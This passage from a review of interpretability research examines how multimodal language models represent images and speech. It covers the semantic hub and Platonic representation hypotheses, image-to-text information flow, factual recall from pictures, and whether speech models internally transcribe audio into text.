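|---|---|---|
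| (1, 0.1) | 1.5, active | 0.5, inactive |
| (1, −0.1) | 0.5, inactive | 1.5, active |

Both directions mostly represent dogs, and their cosine similarity is 0.98. But the small second coordinate determines which feature passes the threshold, so each feature responds to only one kind of input. A researcher would therefore not find a single feature shared by the photograph and the caption.

To find such pairs, Papadimitriou and colleagues defined a bridge score:

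bridge(i, j) = (average of zᵢ for a picture × zⱼ for its caption) × cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

Here dᵢ and dⱼ are the features' directions. The score is high when the two features have similar directions and activate together on matching pictures and captions. For example, one image feature for surfboards had links to a group of related text features.

The result is reliable only for common features. Across five SAEs trained from different random starting points, the average similarity between matched features was 0.16, but it was 0.92 for the 512 most active features, which accounted for about 99% of the activation. Rare features, such as one for yaks, often changed from one SAE to the next.

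These findings show that an SAE can split one shared concept into two features, but they do not apply directly to image tokens in a language model, because CLIP's training explicitly rewards similar vectors for a picture and its caption. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) tries to avoid some of the limits of fitting an SAE after training by training CLIP to produce sparse features that work for both images and text.

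### The semantic hub hypothesis

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposes more broadly that the middle layers of language models represent inputs with similar meanings near one another, whether the input is English, Chinese, code, an image or a sound. It also proposes that representations in this shared space can be interpreted, to some extent, as words in the language that dominated the model's training. The name comes from a neuroscience theory in which one brain region combines information from the different senses.

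The first claim predicts, for a picture and its caption:

similarity(picture, its caption) > similarity(picture, another caption)

A model can pass this test despite a large geometric modality gap, since both captions may be far from the picture. Wu and colleagues compared 1,000 photographs with their captions in LLaVA and Chameleon, and 1,000 sound clips with their labels in the audio model SALMONN. In all three models, matching pairs had more similar representations than mismatched ones. The same was true of 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences in four language models, most clearly in the middle layers.

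Wu and colleagues used the logit lens for the second claim. When Llama-3 read Chinese text, the English translation of the next word was more probable than the Chinese word from layer 17 until layer 31, near the end of the network. When Llama-2 read lists in Python code, the word "and" was prominent at the commas in the middle layers, although "and" would not be valid code there.

The evidence from images was weaker. When LLaVA processed plain red, green, blue or black pictures, the correct color was the top word at slightly more than 20% of patches at best. In Chameleon, patches matched the labels of the objects they showed more closely than they matched random labels at only one middle layer, and that difference was not statistically significant.

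Wu and colleagues then changed hidden states using English words and checked whether the output changed in the expected way:

| Input and model | Change to the hidden states | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish text, Llama-2 | Add the difference between "Bad" and "Good" | Average sentiment score fell from 0.144 to 0.097 |
| "4=1+", Llama-2 and Llama-3 | Add the difference between "two" and "three" | The model wrote "2+1" instead of "3"; such edits worked in over 90% of cases at best |
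| Call to Python's "range" function, Llama-2 | Add the difference between "start" and "end" | The model added a starting value in up to 67% of cases |
| Picture with two colors, Chameleon | Replace the states for one color with the difference between a new color word and the old one | The model named the new color and the unchanged one in over 80% of cases at the best layer |
| Animal sound, SALMONN | Add the difference between another animal's name and the original | Answers to "Is this animal a mammal?" shifted as intended |

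In the arithmetic test, the model output the number added to its hidden state and then added 1 to keep the equation correct, so later processing used the changed value. The two-color test is evidence against a general bias toward the new color word, because such a bias would probably have affected both colors.

However, these interventions do not show that the original image states resembled English words. Chameleon could use the word vectors that Wu and colleagues inserted at the image positions, but in Serra and colleagues' measurements, its own image states stayed far from the text states and matched object labels only weakly. A model may be able to process a word at an image position even if it normally represents images differently.

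### English, or nearest to English

If the logit lens gives an English word while a model reads Chinese, the model might be translating into English internally, or it might be using a language-neutral representation that is closest to an English word.

Suppose the first coordinate of a hidden state stands for the concept "write", and the second and third mark English and Chinese. The output vectors are (3, 2, 0) for the English word and (2, 0, 2) for the Chinese one. A state of (1, 0, 0) contains the concept and nothing specific to either language. The logit lens gives the English word a score of 3 and the Chinese word a score of 2, so the English word gets 73% of the probability. Training on mostly English text could cause this difference by linking the concept more strongly to the English word.

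Wu and colleagues' comparison of language models fits this second explanation better. In Baichuan-2, which was trained mainly on Chinese, the middle-layer representations were closer to Chinese words even when the input was English. BLOOM, whose training data was more balanced, had no clear dominant language in its middle layers, and the closest tokens were mostly symbols without a clear meaning. Yet BLOOM represented translations as more similar than unrelated sentences. A model can therefore have a shared space whose representations are not closest to words in English or any other language.

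The interventions do not show whether Llama translates Spanish text into English internally or uses language-neutral concepts that English words also activate, since English words could steer a Spanish text in either case. In Llama-2, the Spanish words "Malo" and "Bueno" left the sentiment score almost unchanged at 0.143, while the English words lowered it more. This might mean that the model's representation space is biased toward English, or only that the model has learned clearer vectors for English words.

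A stronger test would use distinctions that English does not normally make. If the middle layers used English, a difference between two Chinese words with the same English translation should disappear there unless the model stored it separately. The logit lens alone cannot show whether the difference disappears, because the states for the two words could give the same English word while differing in other directions.

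### Why a simple connector might be enough

The semantic hub hypothesis concerns one model that processes several kinds of input. Huh, Cheung and colleagues propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that even separately trained models are becoming more alike. They argue that images and text reflect the same world, and that larger models trained on more tasks converge toward a shared statistical model of it. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only the shadows of real objects.

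This would help explain why a single matrix can connect an image encoder to a language model. If both networks already place buses close to trucks and far from trees, the connector mainly has to convert one set of coordinates into the other.

Huh and colleagues give a mathematical argument for an idealized case. Some training methods reward a model for giving two observations *a* and *b* a large inner product if they occur together more often than chance. The ideal inner product is then, apart from a constant,

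K(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together. If every event in the world corresponds to exactly one picture and exactly one sentence, these probabilities are the same for pictures and for text, so the ideal inner products are the same too. Real data breaks this assumption, since one sentence can describe many different pictures. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this, and found that image and text models agreed more when captions were more detailed.

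To measure agreement between real models, they used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each one, they found the *k* = 10 most similar pictures according to an image model and the 10 most similar captions according to a language model:

agreement = average over items of (number of neighbors in common / k)

Language models that were better at predicting text matched image models more closely. But the highest score was 0.16, meaning that on average the two models shared fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbors. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference between the models.

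*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) later found that larger models can get higher similarity scores for purely statistical reasons. Measures such as CKA give positive scores even for unrelated data, and these scores rise as the vectors get longer relative to the number of examples. Researchers also often report the best score among all pairs of layers. Two models with 30 layers each have 900 such pairs, which makes a high score by chance more likely.

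To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which picture went with which caption and used the resulting scores as a baseline. The trend toward greater similarity in CKA and other global measures then largely disappeared. Items still tended to have the same nearest neighbors across models, but not at similar distances. The researchers propose that models converge only on which items are close to each other.

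Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that even this remaining agreement is coarse. In a collection of only 1,024 items, the ten nearest neighbors of a car may just be the other vehicles. When there are millions of items, an image model can find cars in the same pose, while a language model finds captions about the same make of car. When they expanded the collection to 15 million items, agreement between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models for the same kind of input still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged collections. Agreement between images and text stayed stable only when the number of neighbors compared, *k*, grew with the collection, to 1% of its size.

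Using photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, Koepke and colleagues found that longer captions stopped improving agreement between image and text models once they reached 100 to 250 words. Measured by CKA, which mostly reflects the broadest differences between items, this agreement reached 83% to 92% of the agreement between two image models, but it reached only 51% to 58% on a measure that ranks all the pairwise distances. Image and text models seem to share broad categories but organize the details differently.

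The scores may also reflect how language models learn. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) trained text models to match different descriptions of the same image instead of predicting the next token. On the same collection of text, these models reached the same agreement with image models as next-token models did, using 42 times fewer examples. But in at least one of the paper's experiments, another model had written many of the descriptions by looking at the images, so the text models may have received some visual information through the descriptions.

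Shared structure could still explain why simple connectors work. A nearest-neighbor score compares the two spaces as they are, whereas a trained matrix can stretch useful directions and remove others. Two models can therefore have few neighbors in common even if a matrix can convert much of one space into the other. Krojer and colleagues' results with DINOv2 support the idea of shared structure, since the encoder's image tokens matched fitting words even though it had never learned from text.

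The success of connectors is weak evidence that models converge on a single representation. A connector could get "bus" into a caption even if the encoder and language model represented only broad categories in similar ways. Conveying details such as the exact pose of a car would depend on what the encoder preserves and what later training teaches the language model to use.

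## How the text side picks up visual information

An image token might closely match the word "bus" without affecting the answer, either because no text position attends to it or because the match appears only after the text positions have stopped using the token.

### Blocking the path from image to text

Attention blocking cuts one path between positions and checks whether the answer changes. In each head, position *i* gives every position *j* a score *s*, and softmax turns the scores into weights:

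weight_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

A researcher can cut the path from *j* to *i* by setting s_ij to minus infinity. The weight becomes zero, and the remaining weights grow so that the total is still 1. Repeating this for different groups of layers shows at what depth the path matters.

When a model describes a picture, the words it generates can attend directly to the image tokens. They can also attend to the prompt text, which has already attended to the image. *What's in the Image?* (2024) blocked each route separately. With only the direct route blocked, the responses still reached an F1 score of 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines completeness and accuracy. When the prompt text could not attend to the image, the model failed completely, even though the generated words could still attend to it. The prompt positions apparently hold a general description of the picture, which they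 pick up mostly in the middle layers. But the complete failure may overstate their role, because training never included prompt positions without image content, and blocking their attention to the image may have disrupted other processing too.

*Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that image information went directly only to the final token and to the role tokens, which mark whose turn it is in the conversation. The paper suggests that the meaning of the question reaches these positions first, and that certain attention heads then bring in image information that fits it. This agrees with the previous result if that study counted role tokens as part of the prompt text.

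It is less clear whether the image tokens first gather their content in one place. *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2024) found that in LLaVA's first attention layer, part of the question attended most to the last image tokens, roughly numbers 540 to 576, and proposed that these tokens summarize the image. Neo and colleagues tested this by blocking attention from the other image tokens to the last row of 24 tokens, and LLaVA-1.5 performed almost as well. The two studies used different tasks, and the blocked row covers only part of the proposed range, but the blocking experiment is stronger evidence because a high attention weight doesn't show what information a token passes on. Chameleon seems to work differently, sending much of its image information through one end-of-image token.

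Studies also disagree about when text positions use the image. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) reports that early layers attend overwhelmingly to the question and that attention to the image grows with depth. *V-SEAM* (2025) reports nearly the reverse order: LLaVA and InstructBLIP process the image in layers 0 to 5, align image and text in layers 6 to 15, and focus on the question text after that. The results may differ because *Seeing but Not Believing* measured attention, while *V-SEAM* restored undamaged states and measured the effect on the answer. If image content has reached the question positions by layer 15, restoring those positions will affect the answer most in the later layers.

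### Do image states stay the same?

The PaliGemma study *Process then Retrieve* used activation patching within a single run. PaliGemma-3B has 18 layers, numbered 0 to 17. The researchers saved the hidden states from layers 2 to 4 and wrote them over the states at layers 15 to 17, first at the image positions and then at the text positions. They compared the output with the normal output by KL divergence, and repeated the test on two other models:

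| Model | Early image states in late layers | Early text states in late layers |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma-3B | 0.20 | 34.23 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0.01 | 11.36 |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 0.28 | 40.89 |

The paper concludes that image states remain unaltered across the layers, while text states need continuous processing. Its other measurements don't fit the claim about image states well. From layer 11 onward, the similarity between an image token's states in consecutive layers declines, reaching about 0.91 between layers 14 and 15, which corresponds to a turn of about 24 degrees. In the last layer, the length of the feed-forward network's addition to the image tokens jumps from about 100 to about 400.

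The KL divergence would also be small if the late layers barely used the image tokens. An image state at layer 15 can affect the answer only through attention in the two remaining layers, and one patched in after layer 17 can't affect it at all. The text patch, by contrast, overwrites the position from which the model takes its answer. Replacing that state with one from layer 4 discards nearly all the computation behind the answer, so a large effect is almost guaranteed.

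Inserting late image states from an unrelated photograph could separate the two explanations. If the output still barely changed, the late layers would not be using the image tokens. If it changed a lot, the early states would be good substitutes for the late ones.

The evidence is mixed on whether text positions pick up most image content in the middle layers. Patching early image states into the middle layers gave a KL divergence of 0.89, more than four times the effect in the late layers, which is consistent with this. But attention to the image peaked at layer 16, which suggests that the late layers still use the image to some extent. In PaliGemma2-10B, patching in early image states raised the correct answer's score from 12.84 to 16.35, so the early and late states were not interchangeable in that model.

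The contrast with text also depends on which layers supply the states. In the 10-billion-parameter model, which has 42 layers, text states from layers 2 to 6 lowered the correct answer's score by 16.70, but those from layers 18 to 22 lowered it by only 0.21. The text states were therefore nearly ready about halfway through the network.

The researchers also disabled the attention heads in PaliGemma-3B that attended most to the image, and had Gemma 3 judge the results:

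| Heads disabled | Acceptable captions | Correct answers to questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 68% |
| 5 | 81% | 72% |
| 10 | 78% | 72% |
| 20 | 66% | 68% |

Captions became steadily worse, but question answering improved slightly and then returned to its starting level. With only 100 to 200 examples per experiment, a four-point change may be due to chance. Question answering may not have declined because the heads that attend most to the image are not the ones that carry the information needed to answer, or because the remaining heads are enough. The paper describes the results as causal evidence that removing these heads makes answers worse, but only the caption results support this.

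### Different components for the same task

*Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) compared how models solve the same problem from text and from an image. The five tasks were counting objects, doing arithmetic, naming the color of the object at a given position in a row, recalling a fact about a person or landmark, and judging the mood of a scene. In the counting task, for example, the model had to count the trees in either a list such as "book tree book cup" or a picture of those objects.

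For each task, Nikankin and colleagues looked for a circuit, a small set of components that can largely reproduce the model's performance. A component was one attention head or one neuron in a feed-forward network, at one position. They estimated each component's effect on the answer, kept the components with the largest effects and replaced the activity of the rest with activity from a prompt that had a different answer. They accepted the smallest set that preserved more than 80% of the advantage the model gave the right answer.

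On average, the text and image circuits shared about 18% of their components, after correction for chance. The overlap was close to zero at the positions that held the list or picture, 12% at the question and 38% at the last position. The average seems much lower than the 0.65 overlap that Shukor and Cord found between image and text tasks. But they selected at least half of all weights, while Nikankin and colleagues' circuits contained on average 7% of the components for text and 15% for images. Shukor and Cord also did not separate positions.

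Different components can still do the same job. When Nikankin and colleagues swapped the question parts of the two circuits, or the parts at the last position, the circuits still worked. Swapping the parts that processed the list or picture reduced performance to the level of random components. The circuits therefore differ mainly in how they process the list or picture.

At the image positions, similarity to the states for the equivalent text increased with depth, but much of the increase came after the later positions had already taken information from them. To make the later states available sooner, Nikankin and colleagues used back-patching. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) had introduced this method for text questions that need two facts in sequence, such as the mother of the inventor of the transistor. It has two steps:

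1. The model processes the prompt, and the researcher saves the states at the image positions from a later layer.
2. The model processes the same prompt again, but the researcher writes the saved states into an earlier layer.

The image content then passes through some of the layers twice, and the text positions can use it earlier. In Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B, this raised accuracy on the image tasks by an average of 4.6 percentage points and closed about 32% of the gap with text. Repeating the procedure usually made results worse, possibly because the states became too different from those the later weights were trained to process.

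Nikankin and colleagues chose the best pair of layers for each model and task, which tends to inflate the gains. Pixtral's 17.8-point improvement at judging mood also raises the average gain, which would be about 3.7 points without it. As a control for the extra processing, they applied the same procedure to the text prompts, and it helped less than it did with images in about 79% of cases. This supports their explanation that image tokens benefit from becoming more text-like earlier, though the patched states may also be better in other ways.

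### Recognized too late to recall facts

Back-patching barely helped with facts about a pictured person or place, adding between 0.3 and 2.4 points. Such questions take two steps. Asked which country a photographed glacier is in, a model has to identify it as the Perito Moreno Glacier and then recall that this glacier is in Argentina. Earlier research on text models found that feed-forward networks in the early layers do much of this recall at the tokens that name the person or place.

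Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, tested whether pictures reach this stage too late. They compared 14 multimodal models on 1,000 questions each, discarding every image that the model could not identify. For models built on an existing language model, they gave the name of the thing to the original language model, not to the multimodal version. They also repeated the test with instructions to reason in writing before answering:

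| Model | Name | Picture | Name, with written reasoning | Picture, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 19% | 35% | 18% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% | 28% | 45% | 37% |
| Pixtral-12B | 41% | 36% | 45% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 28% | 35% | 43% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40% | 40% | 41% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 73% | 79% | 79% |

Eleven of the 14 models did worse with pictures when they answered directly. The smallest drops, of two or three points, are close to what chance could produce. Lost knowledge may explain part of the larger drops, because image training also changed the weights of the language models inside the LLaVA models. Asking LLaVA itself about the written name would show how much of the drop comes from lost knowledge.

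To find the layers involved, Venhoff and colleagues added noise to the name or the image tokens and estimated which layers could restore the answer. In the text models, the early layers at the name and the middle-to-late layers at the last position mattered. When given a picture, the three LLaVA models they examined used only the middle-to-late layers at the last position, while Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B used both sets of layers.

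Linear probes showed the same division. They could reliably identify the pictured object only from the middle-to-late layers in the LLaVA models, but from the first layers onward in Gemma and Qwen. The probes used hidden states at the question positions, so they show when the object's identity reaches the question, not when it becomes available in the image tokens. The late results in LLaVA are therefore compatible with LatentLens, which finds fitting words at the image positions from the start. LLaVA may recognize the object early but transfer that information to the question positions late.

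For each LLaVA model, Venhoff and colleagues then took 100 questions that the original language model had answered correctly but the LLaVA model had not. They copied the language model's early feed-forward outputs for the written name into LLaVA's early layers. This corrected 35% of the answers on average, compared with 16% when they chose the position at random and 13% with back-patching. However, they chose the position by estimating where the copied outputs would most favor the language model's answer, and those outputs may already have contained the missing fact. The experiment shows that LLaVA can use the fact if it arrives early, but not that late recognition was why it was missing.

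Written reasoning gives the model another chance, because once it has written "Perito Moreno Glacier", the name passes through all the layers as text. Most models benefited more from this when given a picture than when given a name, but LLaVA-1.5-7B did not.

Gemma-3-12B did equally well with names and pictures here, but in Nikankin and colleagues' factual task it scored 80.7% with names and 66.5% with pictures. The two tasks used different questions, and Nikankin and colleagues kept pictures that the model failed to identify. Much of the 14-point gap may therefore come from the model failing to recognize what was pictured rather than failing to recall facts about it.

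*GraphSeer* (2026) tested a newer model, Qwen3.5-27B, on two sets of 500 difficult questions about pictured things. The model could name the thing in 35% and 47% of cases but answered only 6% and 11% of the questions correctly. When the question included the name, it still answered only 8% and 14% correctly. Most of the failures on these questions therefore came from missing knowledge, and at most a small part came from failing to recognize the pictured thing.

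### A visible difference that did not change the answer

In a small test posted on an online forum in July 2026, LLaVA-1.5-7B was asked whether there was a lamp in each of 39 pictures without one. It answered "yes" every time. It also answered "yes" every time there was a lamp, so its answer did not depend on whether the picture contained one.

The hidden states did differ. The author applied the Jacobian lens to the image tokens and recorded each word's rank among the 32,000 vocabulary entries. Words for objects in the picture had a median rank of 16, while the word for the absent lamp had a median rank of 111. The plain logit lens showed a similar separation.

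When asked which of two objects was in the picture, such as a lamp or a dog, LLaVA was right 77 times out of 78, counting "Dalmatian" as a correct answer for a dog. It could evidently use the difference between the two objects. To choose between a lamp and a dog, the model only has to compare two signals, while a yes-or-no question requires a cutoff for how strong a signal has to be. A rank of 111 is still within the top 0.4% of the vocabulary. LLaVA may have the evidence but lack a suitable cutoff, or its general tendency to answer "yes" may outweigh the evidence.

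The question also strengthened the signal for the lamp. In this test, the question came before the image, so the image tokens could attend to it. Absent objects that the question did not mention had a median rank of 430.

The author then exchanged the amounts of "dog" and "cat" in the hidden states at the prompt and image positions. An exact exchange left the model evenly divided between the two, but when the edit was 25% to 50% stronger, the model described a Dalmatian as a cat with black and white spots. Swapping two unrelated words at the same strength had no effect. The need for a stronger edit suggests that the states also contained information about the dog outside these two word directions. Because the edit included the prompt positions, it doesn't isolate the contribution of the image tokens. The test covered one model and 13 kinds of object, so the exact figures may not hold for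 other models or objects.

### How many errors involve unused information

*Encoded but Unused* estimates how often this kind of failure occurs. In its experiments, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered questions about the color, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs, choosing from a fixed list of answers. For each wrong answer, probes tested whether the image tokens contained evidence of both the object and its correct attribute.

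The attribute probe used the logit lens to check whether the right word, such as "red", ranked above the other colors at the object's patches, and combined the results from all layers. The probes found both kinds of evidence for 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

Since a probe can be wrong, the paper also calculates a lower bound. It adds noise to the object, which weakens the evidence, and runs the probe again:

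share of errors with unused evidence ≥ 1 − (share of errors where the probe finds nothing) / (the same share after adding noise)

For LLaVA, the probe found nothing in 15.6% of errors. The published bound of 77.5% implies that this share rose to about 69% after the noise, since 1 − 0.156/0.69 ≈ 0.775. The bound for Qwen is 61.0%.

The bound assumes that the probe detects missing evidence at least as reliably in the original pictures as in the noisy ones. This could fail if the probe relies on typical colors. If the model recognizes a banana but has no information about its actual color, "yellow" may still rank high because bananas are usually yellow. The noise hides the banana as well as its color, so the probe would come up empty more often in noisy pictures than in cases like this, and the bound would be too high.

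Some of the visual information described as unused may appear too late for the model to use. In Qwen, evidence of color and of the object rises sharply near the end of the network, when the text positions may already have received most of the visual information they use. The probe combines all layers, so it counts this late evidence too.

To test whether the model could use the evidence, *Encoded but Unused* added 2 to the attention scores from the text to the object's image tokens in every layer. This multiplies the tokens' weight by about 7.4 before the weights are scaled to add up to 1. If these tokens had received 5% of a position's attention, they would receive 28% after the change. The change corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had found evidence, compared with 12% of the other errors. It also made about 5% of correct answers wrong.

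The difference supports the claim that some errors occur because the model uses available information poorly. But about three-quarters of the errors where the probe had detected evidence remained even after the researchers showed the model where to look. Some of these may need a different fix, and in others the probe may have detected evidence that the model had no way to use.

### Replacing words with pictures

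Larger performance gaps appear when a model has to combine several pictures with text. *TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) replaced words such as "cards" and "gas tank" with generated pictures in 1,516 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The questions averaged about 4.6 pictures each.

All 42 models did worse with pictures. The drop ranged from 4.2 to 47.4 percentage points and averaged 19.6. Models trained to reason before answering lost 10.1 points on average, and the others lost 25.5.

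Unclear pictures could explain some of the loss. Two people checked 213 of the pictures by choosing each one's meaning from four options, and they were right about 92% and 89% of the time. Because each question contains several pictures, a noticeable share of questions may include one that a person would misread. But the best model lost only 4.2 points on the same questions, so unclear pictures cannot account for most of the larger drops.

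Hua and colleagues tested two other explanations on nine models. To check whether the extra image tokens distracted the models, they restored the original words and added blank white images of the same size. Accuracy stayed within one point of the text-only result. They then replaced the words with pictures of the written words. Seven of the nine models lost between 0.4 and 7.0 points, much less than with pictures of the things themselves. For these seven, most of the gap comes from interpreting natural images rather than from receiving content as image tokens. The other two, LLaVA-OneVision and the smallest InternVL3, lost nearly as much with pictures of written words as with pictures of the things themselves.

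Asking three ordinary models to reason step by step did not reliably reduce the gap on Hua and colleagues' questions, possibly because a model may misinterpret one of several pictures and then reason from the mistake. Step-by-step reasoning had helped many models in Venhoff and colleagues' factual test, where each question concerned one thing that the model had already identified correctly, so writing the thing's name could solve much of the problem.

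Training on mixed text and pictures helped more. Hua and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B on additional examples in which pictures replaced some of the words, which reduced its gap from 23.2 to 16.7 points. Training on the same examples as plain text increased the gap to 26.8 points.

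## How speech and other sounds are represented

Speech allows a stricter test of the translation account than pictures do, because a recorded sentence has one correct transcript, while many words could describe a patch of a photograph. Researchers can therefore check whether the right word appears at the right moment. A model that turned speech completely into text would lose the things a transcript leaves out, such as pitch, emotion and background noise.

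### From sound waves to speech sounds

An audio encoder makes it hard to tell where in a model speech starts to resemble language. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 is a useful test case because it has 48 layers and no encoder. In *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, Rahul, B. S. and colleagues (2026) ran 4,620 recorded English sentences through it without a text prompt and trained linear probes at every layer.

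R² is the share of the variation in pitch or loudness that a probe predicts, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. R² for pitch rose from −0.02 at the input to 0.93 at layer 4, and R² for loudness peaked at 0.94 at layer 5. The probes were best at identifying phones (single speech sounds such as "sh") and the beginnings of words at layer 11. For the 57 kinds of phone, the average F1 score rose from 0.04 at the input to 0.65.

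The low starting value for pitch doesn't mean that the input lacks pitch information. The input vectors are a linear function of the sound wave. Turning a wave upside down leaves its pitch and loudness unchanged but reverses the sign of every linear measurement, so a linear probe can recover almost nothing about either until a nonlinear step has processed the wave.

After layer 11, the score for phones fell to 0.13 at layer 24 and 0.08 at the last layer. The score for pitch fell more slowly, to 0.46 and then 0.24. The model may be replacing sounds with words, since it no longer needs the separate sounds once it has recognized "bus." But Rahul and colleagues did not probe for whole words, and the model may also still represent phones in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

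### Transcription without transcription training

In *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026) looked for whole words in models that take in and produce speech as discrete codes from a 500-entry codebook. These models are built on the text models Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. Their training mixes text tokens and speech codes within a sentence. For example, "The monkey climbed" might appear as text, the next few words as speech codes, and "tree" as text again. Each word appears in only one form, and the model learns only to predict the next token, so it never has to transcribe the speech.

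The researchers applied the logit lens at the speech positions and compared the total probability of all text tokens with that of all speech codes. In the main Llama model, speech codes dominated up to layer 2, and text tokens dominated from there to about layer 25. Speech codes dominated again in layers 26 to 28, which is unsurprising because the model has to output them. When the input was text, text tokens dominated throughout. The pattern was the same when the researchers counted only the 200 most probable tokens. This check matters because the text vocabulary is far larger than the codebook and could collect more probability for that reason alone.

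To find out whether these text-like states contained the spoken word, Sternberg and colleagues used 282 short synthesized prompts, such as "The capital of France is", and 2,100 natural recordings. They counted a word as recovered if its first token was in the top ten at any of the word's speech positions in any layer. These are the results for the main Llama model:

| Method | Current word, synthesized | Current word, natural speech | Next word, synthesized |
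|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 62% | 72% | 24% |
| LatentLens | 68% | 40% | 41% |
| Linear probe | 88% | 89% | 31% |

This way of counting gives each word many chances to match. With LatentLens, unrelated words of similar frequency appeared in the top ten for about 15% of the synthesized words, so chance explains only a small part of the result. But the logit lens figure falls from 62% to 37% if the word must rank first, and to 34% if only the last speech position of each word counts. A spoken word typically covered six positions, and when the logit lens found the word at a given layer, it usually found it at only one or two of them.

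Some readouts changed as the model received more of a word. "Lime" first appeared as "lie", and "kingdom" as "king". The logit lens also gave "line" for "lime", an error a person might make too. These are selected examples, but they suggest that the model predicts a word from the sounds so far and then updates its prediction. The readout also sometimes included words that had not yet been spoken. After "The capital of the United Kingdom is", it included "London", and across the prompts the correct answer was in the top ten at the last word in 42% of cases.

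### The training that produces the transcript

Sternberg and colleagues trained further versions of the Llama model to find out what causes this behavior. They changed the starting weights and the share of training tokens that came from mixed speech and text:

| Starting weights | Training data | Current word in top ten (logit lens) |
|---|---|---|
| Text model | One-third mixed | 48.8% |
| Text model | Two-thirds mixed | 49.1% |
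| Text model | Five-sixths mixed | 2.7% |
| Text model | Separate speech and text | 3.8% |
| Text model | Speech only | 0.2% |
| Random | Separate speech and text | 5.8% |
| Random | One-third mixed | 2.2% |

The effect nearly vanishes without text pretraining or without mixed sentences. This is likely because pretraining supplies the representations of words, and mixed sentences train the model to use them with speech, since it often has to continue a spoken phrase in writing. The version with one-third mixed data follows the same recipe as the main model but scored 13 points lower, so small differences in this table may not mean much, though the drops to below 6% are far larger than 13 points.

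The failure at five-sixths is harder to explain. Sternberg and colleagues suggest that so much mixed data may leave too little pure speech and pure text. They used only the logit lens for this comparison, so the low-scoring versions might still represent the words in a form that this method does not detect. When they counted matches in the top thirty tokens instead of the top ten, four of the five low-scoring versions recovered 16% to 25% of words, compared with 62% and 65% for the two successful ones. The signal in those four may therefore be weak rather than absent, although a longer list also allows more matches by chance.

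Models from which more words could be recovered also more often preferred true spoken facts to false ones, with a rank correlation of 0.70. This does not show that the internal transcript helps the model recall facts, because text pretraining could separately improve word recovery and factual recall, and the researchers did not alter the transcript to test its effect.

### When a speech model amounts to a transcriber plus a text model

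An older way to build a voice assistant is a cascade, in which one program transcribes the speech and a text model answers the transcript. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, asks when a model that takes in sound directly does the same thing. The hypothesis covers tasks where the transcript is enough:

I(A; Y | T) ≈ 0

Here A is the audio, T the transcript and Y the correct answer. The formula means that once the transcript is known, the audio provides almost no further information about the answer. On tasks where this holds, a speech model and a cascade should give the same answers, including the same wrong ones.

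A fair comparison needs the same language model on both sides. Billa therefore paired Whisper, a widely used speech recognizer, with the language model inside each speech model. This made a considerable difference. On commonsense questions, the agreement between a speech model called Ultravox and a cascade rose from a kappa of 0.65 to 0.78 when the cascade used Ultravox's own language model. Agreement on the other tasks varied widely:

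| Task | Ultravox and its cascade | Qwen2-Audio and its cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Topic of a news story | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Positive or negative review | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Emotion in television dialogue | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Sarcasm in television dialogue | 0.55 | 0.05 |

Ultravox behaves almost like a cascade on the first task. When it and its cascade both misclassified a news story, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. In 81% of these shared errors the transcription was correct, so the mistake came from the language model. In other cases they shared a transcription error, as when both turned "mountie" into "Amante" and lost the clue that a question was about Canada.

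Qwen2-Audio differs more from its cascade, but not because it uses the sound better. Its accuracy on sarcasm was 52.8%, barely above guessing. The speech models were also less robust to noise than the cascades. At the highest noise level, the cascade with the larger Whisper model lost 0.5 to 4.2 points of accuracy on tasks where the transcript is enough, while the speech models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on reviews and commonsense questions.

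Similar answers do not prove that a transcript exists inside the model, so Billa also applied the logit lens. At Ultravox's last layer, 34% of the tokens the lens produced were in the real transcript. The best figure for Qwen2-Audio was 23%, at layer 28. Billa then gave Ultravox's readout to a separate copy of its language model, as if it were a transcript. The copy's answers agreed with Ultravox's at a kappa of 0.94 on news topics, but only 0.25 on commonsense questions and 0.14 on reviews. A few words such as "football" can identify a topic, but the meaning of a review can depend on a single "not". Ultravox must use information about the review that this readout misses.

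The last experiment removed text information from the hidden states with LEACE, a method that deletes the directions from which a linear probe could recover a concept. Deleting the directions that predict the first word of the speech cut accuracy to between 0% and 0.3% on every task in both models. Deleting the same number of random directions only lowered Ultravox's accuracy on news topics from 82.9% to 78.9%. Billa concludes that the text representations are causally necessary.

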